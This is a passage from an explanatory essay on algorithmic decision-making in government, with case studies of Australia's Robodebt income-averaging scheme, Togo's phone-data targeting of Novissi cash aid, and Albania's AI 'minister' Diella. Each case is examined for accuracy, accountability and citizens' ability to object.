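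Ruth would also find it hard to object, because a patient who never gets a call about a programme may not know that it exists, let alone that software ranked her below someone healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had both the scores and the medical records. A hospital that buys such a score today can't assume that its product has the fault reported in 2019, or that the fault has since been fixed. It would have to check whether its Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill.

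### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from welfare recipients in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It began as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", in which officials took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed that the person had earned it evenly over the year.

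That assumption is wrong for anyone with seasonal or casual work. Suppose, to simplify the rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. Jess picks fruit for half the year and earns $1,600 a fortnight. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, reports this honestly and receives the 13 × $500 = $6,500 she is entitled to.

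Jess earns 13 × $1,600 = $20,800 for the year, which averages $800 over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned $800 in a fortnight would lose ($800 − $100) × 0.5 = $350 of the benefit, so by this calculation the government overpaid her by $350 in each of 13 fortnights. She receives a claim for $4,550, although she owes nothing.

Averaging would produce the same claim against two other people who earned $20,800 and received $6,500 in benefits, but did not declare what they earned while claiming them.

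| Person | Earnings per fortnight on the benefit | Earnings per fortnight in the rest of the year | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jess | $0 | $1,600 | $0 | $4,550 |
| Lee | $800 | $800 | $4,550 | $4,550 |
| Sam | $1,600 | $0 | $6,500 | $4,550 |

The method gives the correct result for Lee, whose earnings are steady, but it produces a false debt for Jess and undercharges Sam. Even the best AI system could not distinguish the three using their annual incomes, which are identical. It would need to know what each person earned each fortnight. Jess might be able to prove her fortnightly earnings with payslips, but someone who received a claim in 2016 for the 2010–11 year would have needed to keep their payslips for five years.

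Officials had warnings that the method was unlawful before the scheme began in 2015. The Department of Human Services set out the main features in June 2014 without identifying any legal barrier. The Department of Social Services took its own legal advice and was told in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports.

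People who challenged their debts at a tribunal won numerous decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Several oversight agencies also held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019 despite these further warnings. In September 2017, when people were questioning whether averaging was lawful, the Social Services legal team asked for advice that would justify it. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes this request as one of the most significant failures the Royal Commission found among the departments' lawyers.

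Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by how much else had gone wrong. Her preface (in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) describes a rushed scheme, public servants who went to great lengths to please ministers looking for savings, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

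Whether the objective was wrong depends on what the objective was. Recovering money that people really owe is a reasonable aim, but averaging served it badly. If the aim was to report savings in the budget, averaging served it well for a while, since it produced claims against people like Jess as well as people like Lee. Those savings did not last, because in 2020 the government settled a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts that Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June.

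Australians therefore had a right to object, and some did so successfully. But a tribunal win cancelled only one person's debt, and officials could still send the same calculation to everybody else. General relief came only in 2020, after the scheme had ended, and establishing who was responsible took much longer. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations in July 2023, some about automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) did not report on the conduct of six people referred to it until March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

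### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when COVID lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes, and its latest census, from 2011, did not cover wealth. So it started with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, identified by the jobs they had listed when registering to vote. About 510,000 people received money in that phase.

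The government then wanted to reach poorer people in the countryside, with help from the charity GiveDirectly, but could afford to pay only 29% of the people in the eligible areas. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped choose the recipients. First they used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Next they surveyed phone subscribers about their possessions and living conditions, and trained an algorithm to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The algorithm could then estimate how poor every other subscriber was.

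The main measure is the exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% whom a method wrongly leaves out. In a group of 1,000 subscribers, there are 290 poor people and money for 290 payments, so each time a method leaves out a poor person, someone less poor gets the payment. The last column of the table applies the published error rates to such a group.

| Way of choosing people | Exclusion error | Poor people reached, out of 290 |
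|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 136 |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 119 |
| The poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 113 |
| The poorest cantons | 67% | 96 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 93 |
| At random | 70% | 87 |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 64 |

Machine learning identified poor people better than any alternative the government could have used at the time, but it still missed more than half of them. The rule from the first phase, which was not designed for rural areas, would have done worse than choosing people at random.

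A detailed household survey would have done better. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, phone data missed 50% of the poorest people, while a formula based on a full register of households missed 37%. Togo had no such register and no time to build one during the pandemic. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* gives $10 to $50 per household as a common budget for screening, whereas assessing another person with an existing algorithm costs very little. At $10 each, screening 150,000 households would have used $1.5 million of a rural budget of about $4 million. J-PAL still recommends using phone data to complement household surveys where they are available.

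Aiken and colleagues could not measure consumption in their phone survey for the rural programme, so they estimated poverty from other answers, using a formula that captures about 48% of the variation in consumption. They used this estimate both to train the algorithm and to test it. The 53% error therefore measures how well one proxy for poverty matched another. In the nationwide simulation, which used actual consumption, the algorithm's advantage over choosing the poorest cantons almost vanished (50% error against 52%). The two tests covered different populations, so the change of measure may not be the only cause of the weaker result. The researchers had also helped to build the system they were evaluating, although they published its failures in unusual detail.

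The predictions also became less accurate over time. When the algorithm or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the poor fell by 10% to 14%, which was nearly as much as the algorithm's entire gain over choosing by district. A government that trained such a system once and never updated it could lose most of the benefit without noticing.

Even with a perfect algorithm, the programme would not have paid most poor people. Aiken and colleagues estimate how many people got past each step, which allows a rough calculation of how many out of 100 poor voters would have remained after each one.

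| Step | Share who get past it | Poor voters remaining, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Try to register | 40% | 40 |
| Complete the registration | 72% | 29 |
| Have phone records to assess | 73% | 21 |
| Selected by the algorithm | 47% | 10 |

This calculation assumes that the steps are unrelated and that poor people try and succeed as often as others, so the final number could be quite inaccurate. If the algorithm had made no mistakes, 21 people would have received money instead of 10. The average successful registration took four attempts. A simpler form, or a radio advertisement that persuaded more people to register, might have helped as many people as a large improvement in machine learning.

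Not owning a phone was another barrier. In rural areas, 71% of men had a phone but only 33% of women, though several people could share one if each had a SIM card. Aiken and colleagues checked whether the algorithm wrongly excluded women more often than men and found that it didn't, but their audit covered only phone users and so left out women who had no phone.

In Togo's Novissi program, the algorithm only produced a list of people to pay, and the money reached them through an existing mobile money system. Togo's two phone companies ran the accounts, which let people receive and spend money with a basic phone, and also supplied the phone records. Novissi paid roughly $10 every two weeks this way, so nobody had to queue at an office during the epidemic. Before the researchers trained the algorithm, the government had already set the objective of paying the poorest people in the poorest cantons.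 A better estimate of poverty would not have helped anyone without that decision, the budget and the accounts.

Aiken and colleagues measured who received the money, but calculated the likely gain in welfare rather than observing it. Even so, cash for a hungry household is a more direct benefit than a corrected medical note or a merged piece of code. Novissi's record is weakest on the right to object. Eligibility depended on a complicated combination of habits, such as how and when someone used a phone, so a rejected applicant would have had little idea what to dispute. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have been easy to explain and check, but would have missed more of the poor. People wrongly rejected by Novissi were no worse off than before, whereas Robodebt's mistakes put people in debt.

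### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella ("sun") would join his cabinet and oversee all public procurement, the contracts through which a government buys goods and services. Diella would be immune to bribes, threats and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The promise went further than Amodei's hopes for AI in public services, which he called vague.

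The objective was popular and fairly clear, since a fair tender goes to the bidder with the best offer. But Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that a month after its promotion, Diella was still giving simple answers on the site, and that the government had published nothing about its training data or who supervised it. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found no public evidence in February 2026 that it had become more than a chatbot.

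A year after the announcement, Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, told the reporting network BIRN that Diella's procurement project was still in development and that its technical specifications were only just complete. El País reported her remarks in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has also presented AI in procurement as a future goal, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency.

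According to the news site Charter 97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a December analysis that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with Kashta's account, and she was in a better position to know whether the system was in use.

Diella is not a minister in the ordinary legal sense and does not appear in the president's list of 16 cabinet members. A separate article of the decree appointing Rama made him responsible for its "establishment and functioning", which the president's office described as a specific function of the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitution has no place for an AI minister, because a minister must be a physical person who answers to citizens. A video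 for parliament showed the avatar describing itself as "constitutional".

Although Rama is responsible for running Diella, El País reports that the government never named anyone who would be legally responsible for a bad decision about a tender. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. A company that lost a contract would need to know who was responsible before it could sensibly complain. The first person to go to court over Diella did so for a different reason. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent the chatbot her face and voice, says she agreed to their use on the website for one year, not to playing a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages, and the government rejects her claim.

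Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella and manages e-Albania and many other government computer systems. In December 2025, a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. By August 2026, prosecutors had examined 19 of the agency's tenders, worth up to about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that officials and a criminal group picked winners in advance and inflated contract values. In July, French police arrested one of the two main businessmen accused, and Albanian police caught the other in August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had asked for.

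No trial has tested these allegations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. El País found no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing. The investigation is therefore not evidence against the software. It does bear on Rama's promise, because although a chatbot cannot take a bribe, the people who maintain it can, and they could change its data or instructions.

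The alleged methods also suggest that an honest evaluator might achieve little alone. Prosecutors say that the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints about tenders. Suppose three companies would build a government database for €8 million, €9 million and €12 million. If threats keep the first two from bidding, an incorruptible AI will award the contract for €12 million because that is the only offer it receives. A more capable system might notice that competitors keep dropping out or that prices are far above those in other countries. It would then have to report this to prosecutors, who have the power to investigate in Albania.

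24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message in November 2026. Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would work alongside it on a range of procurement tasks. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him adding that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it by hand. That would give losing bidders a protection that Diella's appointment had not, provided they can also appeal to someone independent of the agency. Albania could test the systems by introducing them in some ministries before others and comparing the prices paid and the number of companies that bid. The number of bidders matters because an audit of the paperwork might find nothing wrong with a tender that only one company dared to enter.
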